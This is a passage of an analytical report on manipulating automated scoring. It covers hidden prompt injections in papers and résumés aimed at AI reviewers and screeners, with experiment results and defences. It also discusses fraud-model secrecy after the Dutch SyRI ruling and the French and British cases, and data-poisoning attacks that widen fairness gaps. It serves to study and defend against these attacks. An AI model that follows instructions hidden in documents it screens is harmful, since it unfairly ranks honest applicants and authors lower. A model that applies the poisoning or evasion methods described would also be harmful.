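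The organisers' traps are not external attacks, because the organisers run the review. Waseda's defence amounts to saying that authors may set traps too. Zhicheng Lin's commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* analyses the practice as research misconduct. Lin's answer to the defence, as Tomorrow's Publisher summarises it, is a good one: consistent requests for praise look more like an attempt to influence the review than to catch AI reviewers. ICML asked for telltale phrases, which would expose a chatbot without helping the paper.

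The analyst next works out what the applicant can change. She controls everything in her own document, including its fonts, colours and hidden fields, but she can't change the employer's instructions, its code or the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that she knows employers use automated screening but not how any particular system works. Unlike many attackers, she also has to allow for a person who may open the file, so her text must survive extraction by the software and stay invisible on the page.

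She wants to rank higher than her qualifications deserve without anyone noticing. To measure whether she succeeds, the analyst has to score the same document with and without the hidden text. Barach counts an attack as successful if the model follows the instruction, the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict improves to the best category.

Test results can be badly misleading without a comparison to the scores the same documents get with no hidden text. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden request for a positive review on two papers that ICLR had rejected. GPT-4o had already given them average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without any hidden text, so someone who looked only at the final scores might have wrongly credited the attack for the high ratings.

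### The attack in NIST's taxonomy

NIST also maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to violate:

- In an availability attack, he stops the system from working properly for its users or slows it down.
- In an integrity attack, he makes its outputs wrong in a way that suits him.
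- In a privacy attack, he extracts information about the training data, the model or the people who use it.
- In a misuse attack, which applies to generative AI, he gets the system to produce something its owner has forbidden.
- In a supply chain attack, he tampers with a model or its data before the operator obtains them.

Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because an attacker can use it to compromise any of the three. The applicant's attack is on integrity. They also classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The applicant targets a generative system already in use, and she needs control of one document and very little knowledge. Hidden keywords are harder to classify because they contain no instruction. They seem closer to evasion, as when a fraud ring adjusts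 its made-up claims until they score low.

The taxonomy leaves out failures that occur without an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can make a system inaccurate, but say these are outside their scope. An analyst who worked through every class in the taxonomy would therefore have no reason to ask whether the model ranks ordinary applications correctly.

### How much hidden text changes the result

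In the largest of these experiments on peer review, Li and colleagues had 12 language models each review 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, with and without a hidden instruction. A doctored font made the instruction look like a harmless notice to human readers, but software extracted the instruction itself. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, Gemini-3-Flash raised 71 per cent to 8 or more when the hidden text was present, while GPT-5.4 raised fewer than 2 per cent.

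The results for ICLR 2025 show how generous some models were before anybody cheated:

| Model | Papers scored 8 or more without hidden text | Share of the other papers that reached 8 with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.3% | 37.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 86.7% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 19.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0% | 0.4% |

The Llama figure in the last column is based on only about eight papers. For Gemini-3-Flash, the attack moved only about 8 per cent of all the papers across the line, because most were already above it.

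In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. They gave one résumé an extra sentence that either praised the candidate or told the model how to rank her, and repeated each test 100 times. When all ten candidates were equally experienced, either sentence moved her up about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o-mini, praise moved her up less than one place and the instruction moved her up 2.4.

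The researchers then tested a mix of five candidates with ten years' experience and five with five years. With DeepSeek, the instruction moved a less experienced candidate up 6.5 places on average. Nobody can start lower than tenth, so the candidate's average final place was 3.5 or better, ahead of some of the stronger candidates. Weaker candidates must therefore have overtaken stronger ones often with this model and this instruction, although Baxi and colleagues say it happened "occasionally". GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Li and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models were much more resistant when reviewing papers, so employers with newer software may be less exposed.

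### Defences

Barach compared two kinds of defence on 104 synthetic documents. Filters that removed hidden text and suspicious phrases still let 16.7 per cent of attacks succeed. Putting the résumé in a marked block and telling the model never to follow instructions inside it stopped every attack. But the screener was a simulation that obeyed only instructions outside the block, which practically guaranteed this result. Real models may still follow instructions inside the block. Tomorrow's Publisher describes a simulation of medical peer review, published in *JAMA Network Open*, in which stricter instructions to three AI systems did not consistently prevent hidden text from raising the scores they gave.

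Detection is difficult because so few résumés contain hidden text. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two missed more than 90 of the 100. The third caught 87 but also flagged nearly all the other résumés. The researchers' own detectors did much better because they compare the text that software extracts with the text a person would see. Even so, about one in seven of the résumés flagged by their faster detector was a false alarm, typically caused by decorative text or a watermark fragment left by a conversion program.

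### Who loses

The employer loses something if it interviews the wrong person, but most of the harm falls on honest applicants. They neither attacked the system nor chose to use it, and they will probably never learn why they were rejected. The attack causes this harm, but the usual measure of the attack's success doesn't include it.

Baxi and colleagues found that hidden text helps less as more candidates use it, and that the benefit almost disappears once about 80 per cent do. They did not study what happens to the others. But places in a ranking are fixed in number, so every place one person gains, somebody else loses. If *k* of *N* applicants add the text, then:

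average places lost by each honest applicant = average places gained by each cheat × *k* / (*N* − *k*)

When one of ten applicants cheats and gains 4.1 places, the other nine lose less than half a place each. When eight cheat and gain only half a place each, the two honest applicants lose two places each. An analyst who measured only the attackers' gains would conclude that the problem was fading, even though the harm to each honest applicant had grown.

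Defences can hurt honest people too. If an employer automatically rejects every flagged application, an applicant can be turned down because of hidden text in a template she downloaded. Auer nearly rejected a paper because of text that its authors had never seen. Many such mistakes would be prevented if a person checked what the detector found, and Zhang and colleagues' detectors make this fairly easy by pointing to the suspicious passage.

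### After a perfect defence

Even if the operator blocks all hidden text, applicants and authors can still word their visible text to get a better rating from the AI system. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded the abstracts of papers without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded about 38 per cent of the time and raised Gemini 3 Flash's rating by an average of 1.31 points out of 10. It took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper. This kind of gaming is hard to prohibit because it looks like ordinary editing.

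The models make mistakes even when papers contain no hidden instructions. The conference had rejected about a quarter of the ICLR 2025 papers in Li and colleagues' sample, yet Gemini-3-Flash scored only 13.3 per cent of the sample below 8. It must have given at least 8 to nearly half of the rejected papers, none of which contained hidden text. For Llama-3.3-70B, the same calculation gives almost nine in ten. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) likewise found that, without an attack, many models recommended acceptance more than 95 per cent of the time. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so some of the rejected papers may have deserved acceptance, but a model that accepts nearly every paper is of little use for choosing between them.

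A model that resists attack can still be inaccurate. GPT-5.4 was hard to manipulate, but on average it rated the ICLR 2025 papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did. An author whose paper went to GPT-5.4 would be at a disadvantage against one whose paper went to Llama, which rated the papers 1.8 points higher than human reviewers did. There also seems to be a group gap between research fields, since several models scored papers on machine learning systems and causal reasoning higher, relative to human reviewers, than papers on neuroscience.

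The experiments on résumés mostly don't examine this side of the problem. Barach explicitly excludes unfair scoring by the operator, leaving it to other tools. Baxi and colleagues used identical templates and varied only experience, so their results can't show whether a model treats men and women differently, for example. Their test does reveal a simpler problem, which is that the model had to rank ten applicants even when they were equally qualified. An employer who interviewed only the top three would turn away seven people for no good reason.

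At hireEZ's rate, about ten of the employer's 1,000 applications would contain hidden text. If all ten attacks succeed and none of those applicants deserved an interview, ten honest applicants lose interviews. If the model gives more than ten of the 100 interviews to the wrong people even when nobody cheats, its ordinary errors do more harm than the attack. The employer can measure those errors only by testing the model on applications without hidden text.

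## The SyRI judgment: secrecy against fraud and the right to contest a decision

To get a false claim past a fraud check, a benefit claimant has to know which facts raise her score, whereas an applicant who hides instructions in a résumé needs to know almost nothing about the employer's software. Public agencies therefore like to keep their fraud models secret. But secrecy also stops honest claimants from finding out why the agency flagged them and whether it was right. The Hague District Court had to deal with this conflict in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, its judgment of 5 February 2020.

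### What SyRI did

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system) linked records that different Dutch public bodies held about the same people to find fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Two or more bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to run a project. They sent their files to a foundation, which replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and ran the coded records through a risk model. Each indicator in the model was worth a number of points, with more for rarer circumstances. If a record scored above a preset cut-off, the foundation decoded it and passed it to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate. The analysts decided who deserved an investigation, and the minister issued a "risk report" on each of those people.

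The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including debts, education, health insurance and civic integration. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. Legislators had given only a few examples of what might look suspicious, such as a bank balance that grew exponentially within a year, or a person with several lock-up garages who registered multiple vehicles in a short time.

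The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette but did not have to tell anyone that a risk report about them existed. People could ask whether they were in the register, where a report could stay for two years. A report could not be the only basis for a penalty, and it did not always lead to an investigation.

### Why the state kept the model secret

The state refused to disclose the model or its indicators, even to the court. It was worried that people would game the model, since "citizens could then adjust their conduct accordingly".

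As a result, the court could not establish what kind of system SyRI was. The claimants, a group of civil society organisations and two writers, described it as an untargeted dragnet that used deep learning. The state called it a simple decision tree that compared existing files. The court wrote that it could not check the state's account. It assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed it.

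### How the court reasoned

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with this right only if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate purpose, such as the country's economic wellbeing. The interference must also be proportionate, and the state must not have a less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose.

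The court agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that the sums involved were large enough to show a pressing social need. The claimants argued that SyRI had produced no results and that the government should check applications better at the start, but the court did not think either argument showed that the law was unnecessary. It also did not object in principle to new technology or risk profiles. Dutch courts had already accepted linking files to select people for checks, in cases with limited data and objective criteria.

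The court ruled that SyRI was disproportionate. The law did not specify which facts could justify suspicion, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The court found it difficult to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without this information. People whose records had not led to a report also could not check whether the government had processed their data properly.

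Secrecy also made discrimination hard to detect. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The claimants argued that this created a feedback loop that confirmed the districts' bad reputation. The court found a risk that the system would make connections based on low income or an immigrant background, and it could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. It did not find that SyRI discriminated. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) had written in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that people who cannot see why a system made a decision have trouble assessing whether it discriminated against them.

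The inspectorate's analysts checked for false positives, but the court considered this insufficient because their method was secret too. No one independent had reviewed a whole project beforehand. Each participating body judged whether its own data were necessary. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding.

The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. But it refused to order the state to disclose the models from two past projects, saying that the claimants could use a separate administrative procedure for that. It also did not rule out a secret model, since it objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". Under the judgment, an agency can therefore either explain its model or find some other way to protect people from its mistakes.

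### When people change what the model sees

The court did not examine whether disclosure would actually have helped fraudsters. Computer scientists study that question under the name strategic classification, after Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, who published the work at a conference in 2016. They describe a game with two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a rule for sorting people. The second, Contestant, sees the rule and may change his features before Jury applies it, but each change costs him something. He makes the change if:

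value of the better decision × increase in his chance of getting it > cost of the change

Jury wants to classify the person by his original features, so it has to choose a rule that still works after he has reacted to it. Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can find a nearly optimal rule efficiently for cost functions they call separable. Roughly, the cost must split into one part that depends on where the person starts and another that depends on where he ends up. For cost functions in general, even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. The game is relevant to SyRI because Jury publishes the rule and defends itself through the rule's design.

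Suppose the invented housing-benefit agency rebuilds its fraud model around two features. A claim gets 20 points if it is filed at night and 40 points if the rent does not appear in the landlord's tax return. The agency holds claims with 50 points or more, so it holds only claims with both features. A false claim that gets through is worth 1,500 euros.

Filing at noon instead of at night is an inconvenience worth perhaps 5 euros. To fake the rent, the fraudster needs a landlord who will declare income he never received and pay tax on it, and who charges 2,000 euros for doing so. If both facts are published, she changes the filing time and does not fake the rent. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes the same behaviour for models that add up weighted features, where people change whichever feature raises their score most per euro.

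Now suppose that 6,000 claims have no matching rent. Of these, 1,000 are false, including 600 filed at night, and 5,000 are valid, including 500 filed at night. If every fraudster reads the published rules and honest tenants don't, the agency gets these results:

| What the agency does | False claims held | Valid claims held |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both features and keeps them secret | 600 | 500 |
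| Uses both features and publishes them | 0 | 500 |
| Uses only the rent and publishes it | 1,000 | 5,000 |

If the agency publishes the fact that its model uses filing time, fraudsters will file at a different time and the model will flag only honest people. The agency can publish the rent check without harm, because evading it would cost fraudsters more than they would gain.

Secrecy doesn't protect the filing time very well, though. Suppose a fraudster has heard a rumour about night claims and thinks it has a one in ten chance of being true. Changing the filing time is then worth 150 euros to her on average, far more than the 5 euros it costs, so she files at noon anyway. Secrecy also makes no difference for a feature that costs 2,000 euros to fake, because she wouldn't fake it even if she were certain of the rule. It matters for features that cost between 150 and 1,500 euros to fake,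 such as an address in another district, which takes a few months' mailbox rental, because she would fake those only if she were more certain than a rumour makes her.

The state could have sorted SyRI's indicators by how easily people could manipulate them. One of SyRI's precursors compared water consumption with registered addresses in 65 municipalities to check people's living situations. Someone who falsely claimed to live alone in a flat that was actually empty could have run the taps to make it look occupied, paying only for the water. Several garages and several newly registered cars are harder to hide than an empty flat.

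The last row of the table shows that features that are hard to fake are also hard for honest people to change. The 5,000 valid claimants cannot make their landlords declare the rent. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this difficulty as "social burden", the average cost to deserving people of getting the right decision. If the agency accepts bank statements as proof of rent, and each tenant spends 10 euros' worth of time obtaining them, the total cost to the 5,000 tenants is 50,000 euros. But they will know to send bank statements only if the agency tells them what the problem is. Disclosure helps them, and fraudsters gain little from it unless they can forge the statements.

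Raising the threshold has a similar effect. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people with a score of 50 are qualified, but the decision-maker requires 52 because people might manipulate their scores. Qualified people with 50 or 51 then have to make an extra effort to be accepted.

Honest people may also game a system to correct its mistakes. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of someone who rewords an inoffensive post to get it accepted after an automated moderator has removed it. A tenant with a valid claim who files at noon to avoid a wrongful hold does much the same. An agency that counts every such change as an attack will overestimate the damage from disclosure.

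### The French family-benefits algorithm

France's family-benefits agency, the CNAF, also used to argue that publishing its model would help fraudsters. It pays more than 108 billion euros a year to 13.8 million households and scores them for the risk of large overpayments. In Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, Bastien Le Querrec of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net describes how the group tried to obtain the source code and the CNAF refused. In December 2022, the French commission on access to administrative documents advised that the agency could keep the current version secret but should release old ones. In 2023, the CNAF handed over versions from 2011 and 2014, after blacking out criteria that it still used.

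The group could run simulations even with these old versions. In *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, the member of parliament Catherine Couturier explained to the government that the model added up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converted the total into a score from 0 to 1. According to Le Querrec, a household's score rose with each additional sign of poverty, and the model also targeted people who received a disability allowance.

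Later statistics from the CNAF itself show the same pattern. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* reports the 2024 figures, as cited by La Quadrature du Net. Households on RSA, the French minimum income, were 13 per cent of recipients but 51 per cent of those the algorithm selected for checks, so they were about seven times as likely to be selected as households not on RSA. Single-parent families were 16 per cent of recipients but 49 per cent of checks, which made them about five times as likely to be selected as other households.

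These ratios don't prove that the model was wrong about poor households. If large overpayments were also seven times as common among RSA recipients, the selection would match the risk. Settling this would require knowing how often the checks found nothing in each group. Even accurate targeting, though, would concentrate checks on poor families, including those whose claims were correct. A check can involve home visits, questions to neighbours and suspended payments, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*. The article also quotes an unpublished opinion in which the Défenseur des droits, France's public rights ombudsman, found that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established".

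On 15 January 2026 the CNAF published the full source code of a new model. LeBigData's *CAF : on sait enfin comment marche l'algorithme de contrôle du RSA* describes it as a logistic regression that uses facts such as household composition, type of work and the amounts received. It leaves out nationality, sex, precise address, how often people log in and how late they reply. Recipients could easily change the last two. They already have to declare many of the facts the model does use, so faking those means making a false declaration, which the checks are meant to detect. Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* reports that a human controller decides whether to act on a score, and that the algorithm accounted for less than 1 per cent of 31.5 million checks in 2024, which could still mean nearly 315,000 checks.

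One of the model's features shows that disclosure can have mixed effects even here. The CNAF now fills in people's quarterly income declarations, and they can report that an amount is too high. CNAF (2025) notes in the minutes of its ethics committee that households who report at least two such differences of 150 euros each are 2.9 times as likely to be among the model's targets. It adds that these reports are rare and usually mistaken. A cheat who knows the rule can keep his false corrections small, but then he gains less. A family whose pre-filled income is too high may decide that correcting it isn't worth the trouble, and lose money it is entitled to.

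The dispute continued after publication. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) reports that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net and 24 other organisations have asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, and want it to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but the court does not appear to have ruled by late November.

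### The British fraud model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took almost the opposite approach to disclosure. It uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. In December 2024 The Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis that the department had released after a freedom of information request. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet tested for differences by race or sex, and it considered continued use of the model reasonable and proportionate, partly because a person makes the final decision.

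In France, outsiders got the code of old models and worked out the effects themselves. In Britain, they got the department's own findings without the model, and the department withheld details that would have shown which groups fared worse. A claimant could learn that outcomes differed between groups, but not whether her own group fared worse. Withholding those details is hard to justify as protection against gaming, since most people can't change their age or nationality to get past a fraud check.

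### Compromises between secrecy and disclosure

One compromise is to show the whole model to auditors who must keep it confidential. They can test it on real records and measure error rates by group without revealing it to fraudsters. This would have met much of the Dutch court's criticism, provided that the auditors were independent and could stop a project. The CNAF's ethics committee only partly fits that description. According to the agency's press material, it includes users' associations and outside experts along with representatives of the CNAF and its local offices. Audits also don't tell individual tenants why their payments stopped.

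Releasing past models lets outsiders choose their own tests, which is how La Quadrature du Net found the pattern that the CNAF had not published. The weakness is delay, as the 2014 version was nine years old when the group received it. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says in its court filing that it asked in January for the 2018 model, which the CNAF was using when it made the challenged decision, and was still waiting for an answer. People selected under that model gain little from seeing its successor. An agency could avoid this delay by releasing each model on the day it stops using it, but only if the new model doesn't depend on the same easily manipulated features.

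Publishing a list of variables without the rules that combine them may be the worst arrangement. France's employment agency, France Travail, is testing a model that selects jobseekers for checks on whether they are looking for work. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026) reports that the group has the list of 26 variables but not the rules, so it can't simulate who is most affected. One variable is whether a jobseeker's CV is visible on the agency's website, so anyone who wants a lower score can still guess what to change.

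Giving reasons to the individual helps most with ordinary mistakes. If the agency tells a tenant that her rent doesn't appear in her landlord's tax return, she can send a bank statement. The agency can tell her this after selecting her claim, when she can no longer change the features that led to the selection. But a single explanation won't reveal a disparity between groups, and a fraud ring could collect hundreds of explanations and reconstruct the rule. The agency can limit the risk of reconstruction by naming only the two or three facts that counted most, which is usually all an honest claimant needs.

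Giving claimants reasons for a decision is also of little use if nobody considers their reply. The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, describes in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) how the timing of fraud findings makes it harder for claimants to give their side, and how little their comments affect the committees that decide on penalties. The empirical study *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025) argues that the French right to information about algorithms is ineffective in practice.

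Agencies can also select some claims for checking at random, which fraudsters cannot game. Random checks also show how common errors are in each group, which an auditor needs to know to judge targeted checks. In minutes published by CNAF (2025), a working group of its ethics committee acknowledged that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. Random selection finds fewer overpayments per check, so an agency has to inspect more honest people to recover the same amount, though they would share that burden equally, whatever their income.

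## Experiments in which attacks and defences change who is treated unfairly

An attacker who alters a fraud model's training records can change the scores of thousands of people without their knowledge, whereas a benefit claimant who files at noon instead of at night changes only her own score. Altering training data in this way is called data poisoning, and NIST's taxonomy classes it as an integrity attack when it skews decisions in the attacker's favour. Researchers long studied poisoning mainly as a way to make models less accurate. Experiments since 2020 have shown that it can also make them less fair, and that a common defence against other attacks can sometimes do the same.

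### How poisoned records widen a group gap

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the attacker's task as one problem inside another. The developer trains a model on whatever records are in the archive and keeps the version that fits them best. The attacker chooses which false records to add, knowing that the developer will do this:

best false records = those that widen the gap most once the developer has trained on real and false records together

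The attacker copies a real record and reverses its label, so that a "valid" claim becomes a "false" one. She then calculates which small change to the record would widen the gap most on clean test data, makes that change, and repeats both steps until further changes barely widen the gap.

Solans and his co-authors tested this attack on sets of 2,000 invented people and on COMPAS, a dataset that records whether 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, were rearrested within two years. In both cases, the attack widened the gap between groups and had a smaller effect on accuracy. A conventional poisoning attack, designed only to cause errors, affected fairness much less. The attacker didn't need access to the real model, because the attack could be developed on a substitute trained on similar data. But once false records exceeded about 20 per cent, this version became erratic and sometimes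 reduced accuracy enough to make the attack noticeable.

The gap can widen without leaving the disadvantaged group worse off. On the invented data, the attack worked mainly by giving favourable decisions to privileged people who didn't qualify. On COMPAS, it also took favourable decisions away from unprivileged people who did qualify. Solans and colleagues say that the same calculation can estimate the most harm that honest mistakes could cause, for example if annotators keep mislabelling photographs of people with a certain skin colour.

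In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler method, the anchoring attack. At the invented housing-benefit agency, the attacker would pick an irregular earner with a valid claim and add copies of her record marked as fraud. He would also add copies of a regular earner's false claim, marked as valid. The next model would learn to classify claims from people similar to the irregular earner as fraud and claims from people similar to the regular earner as valid. In a more selective version, the attacker would pick targets who resemble many other people in the data, so that each copy affects more of them.

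A second method maximises the statistical association between a person's group and the model's decision. In tests on COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a survey of drug use, with gender as the group, this method widened the gaps between groups the most, while the anchoring attack was subtler.

Mehrabi and colleagues suggest two motives for such attacks. An attacker might want better credit decisions for themselves, or might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. An attacker with the second motive would benefit if the agency's own tests found the unfairness.

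Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, reran the anchoring attack with as many false records as real ones. They generated 100 sets of false records and used the set that left the model most accurate. They also tested a new attack of their own. They measured the gap as the larger of two differences between men and women, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate. On COMPAS, accuracy and the gap changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

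| Type of model | Accuracy, anchoring attack | Gap, anchoring attack | Accuracy, new attack | Gap, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.3 | +33.6 | −28.1 | +77.0 |
| Naive Bayes | −1.5 | +13.2 | −41.9 | +77.5 |
| Decision tree | −1.3 | −5.0 | −30.6 | +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −5.3 | +3.4 | −4.4 | +15.9 |

The anchoring attack on logistic regression is the clearest case of an attack widening the gap while barely changing accuracy. The same attack made the gap slightly smaller for the decision tree. The new attack widened the gap for every type of model, but for three of the four it lowered accuracy by at least 28 points, which any developer would notice. These figures don't support the claim in Chan and Tong's abstract that the new attack's effect on accuracy is often comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse.

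The amount of planted data is also unrealistic for many targets. If the agency's archive held 50,000 investigations, the attacker would have to plant another 50,000 without anybody noticing.

Collaborative training is easier to attack, because several organisations, such as banks, train a shared model without pooling their records, and any of them could be dishonest. In *Fairis* (2026), one of three participants trained its part of the model to be unfair, and its own gap reached roughly 0.39 to 0.86, where 0 means equal treatment. On Taiwanese credit data, a defence cut the weight of the attacker's contribution by 77 per cent. But the honest participants still had gaps of 0.41 to 0.54 under every method, because the data were badly unbalanced. A security analyst could therefore report that the defence had worked, even though borrowers would hardly have benefited.

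### An attack that passes the accuracy check

Suppose the housing-benefit agency tests each retrained fraud model on 10,500 claims whose true status it knows. It accepts the new model if accuracy has fallen by less than half a percentage point. An attacker has planted false records in the training data but has not touched the test claims.

| Test claims | Number | Old model holds | Old model lets through | Poisoned model holds | Poisoned model lets through |
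|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earners, valid | 2,000 | 80 | 1,920 | 140 | 1,860 |
| Irregular earners, false | 100 | 60 | 40 | 75 | 25 |
| Everyone else, valid | 8,000 | 80 | 7,920 | 20 | 7,980 |
| Everyone else, false | 400 | 240 | 160 | 220 | 180 |

The old model makes 360 mistakes and the poisoned model makes 365, so accuracy falls from 96.57 to 96.52 per cent and the poisoned model passes. It would also pass a check on the overall false positive rate, since both models wrongly hold 160 of the 10,000 valid claims. But the false positive rate has risen from 4 to 7 per cent for irregular earners and fallen from 1 to 0.25 per cent for everyone else, widening the gap from 3 to 6.75 percentage points.

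The overall rate hides this because it weights each group by its size:

overall rate = 0.2 × irregular earners' rate + 0.8 × everyone else's rate

A rise of 3 points for a fifth of the claimants cancels out a fall of 0.75 points for the rest. The smaller a group is, the more an attacker can harm it without changing the total much.

Even a gap check can miss the attack if it uses the wrong measure. Solans and colleagues designed their attack around the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, the share of a disadvantaged group that gets a favourable decision should be at least 80 per cent of the share in the advantaged group. The poisoned model lets through 89.8 per cent of irregular earners' claims and 97.1 per cent of everyone else's, a ratio of 0.92. It therefore passes, although it is 28 times as likely to hold a valid claim from an irregular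 earner as one from anyone else. The four-fifths rule is better suited to hiring, where refusals are common, than to a system that lets nearly every claim through.

The agency also needs test claims that the attacker couldn't have altered. If it draws them from the same archive as the training data, it may be comparing the model's answers with the attacker's labels. It is safer to use claims that caseworkers have recently picked at random and checked.

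An attacker may also interfere with the fairness audit itself. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) tests an auditing method against an adversary who corrupts some of the data the auditor relies on. On COMPAS, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, and the adversary failed to conceal the gap in all five runs. Against a competing method, the adversary succeeded in 20 per cent of runs. These experiments are small, but they suggest that the agency should ask how well a fairness audit would withstand deliberate interference.

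Poisoning requires a way to alter the training data. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes attacks that exploit demographic bias already present in a finished model, without access to its data or weights. In a crude version of such an attack on the agency, a fraud ring that learned the model rarely flags people with regular wages could forge payslips showing regular wages to avoid being flagged. The internal harm to irregular earners would then also be a security weakness, so reducing the bias would help both the tenants and the security team.

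### Defences that move the errors

Developers often protect a model against altered inputs by adversarial training, which means training it on inputs that an attacker has already made as difficult as possible. It turns the security designer's minimax game into a training procedure:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ*, with |*δ*| ≤ *ε*, of loss( *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y* ) ]

Here *x* is a person's record, *y* is the correct answer, *f* is the model and *θ* is its adjustable settings. The attacker may change the record by *δ*, which is at most *ε* in any feature. For each record, the inner part finds the change that causes the largest loss. The outer part chooses the settings that minimise the average of these losses. In practice, the developer alternates between the two, changing each record several times in the direction that increases the loss and then adjusting the model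 to handle the altered records.

Adversarial training can affect groups differently. Suppose the agency holds every claim that scores 50 or more, and fraudsters can lower their scores by up to 5 points. After adversarial training, the model behaves roughly as if the threshold were 45. It catches the disguised false claims, but it also holds valid claims that score between 45 and 50. If 2 per cent of irregular earners' valid claims and 0.25 per cent of everyone else's fall in that band, the share of valid claims wrongly held rises from 4 to 6 per cent for irregular earners and from 1 to 1.25 per cent for everyone else. Irregular earners are a fifth of claimants, but they bear 4,000 of the 6,000 additional wrongful holds a year.

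In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training of image classifiers raised errors more for some classes of image than for others. Researchers have since proposed corrections, many of them meant to equalise performance across classes. But Rivas and Frank point out in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) that the groups in such studies are labels, not protected groups of people.

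A class is a possible answer, such as "cat" or "truck", whereas a group consists of people who may each deserve different answers. The agency has only two classes, valid and false claims. If a defence made the model worse at recognising valid claims from everybody alike, it would treat the classes unevenly without widening the gap in wrongful holds. Rivas and Frank use an identity that shows how errors on classes turn into differences between groups:

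share of a group accepted = share who qualify × true positive rate + share who don't qualify × false positive rate

Suppose 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women qualify for a loan, and a model accepts 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the others. It accepts 31 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women, a gap of 14 points. If adversarial training lowers the true positive rate from 80 to 60 per cent for both sexes, the model accepts 25 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women. The gap shrinks to 10 points, even though qualified applicants of both sexes are worse off. The image results are a good reason to measure group gaps after adversarial training, but we can't predict from them which way the gaps will move.

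There is less direct evidence on people. In 2021, Sooksatra and Rivas found that adversarial training could increase one measure of unfairness on Adult, a US dataset for predicting whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. In 2026, Rivas and Frank used 45,222 records from the same dataset to compare three ways of training. In the third, they added a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The table gives their results for logistic regression, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on people earning above $50,000 and its accuracy on people earning below it. The last column is the difference between men and women in the share of actual high earners that the model classifies correctly.

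| Training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, under attack | Gap in positive predictions, no attack | Gap in positive predictions, under attack | Gap among high earners, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.45% | 64.12% | 18.95 points | 23.85 points | 12.21 points |
| Adversarial | 74.02% | 71.88% | 18.48 points | 19.18 points | 17.32 points |
| Adversarial with fairness limit | 69.14% | 67.30% | 9.13 points | 9.17 points | −2.97 points |

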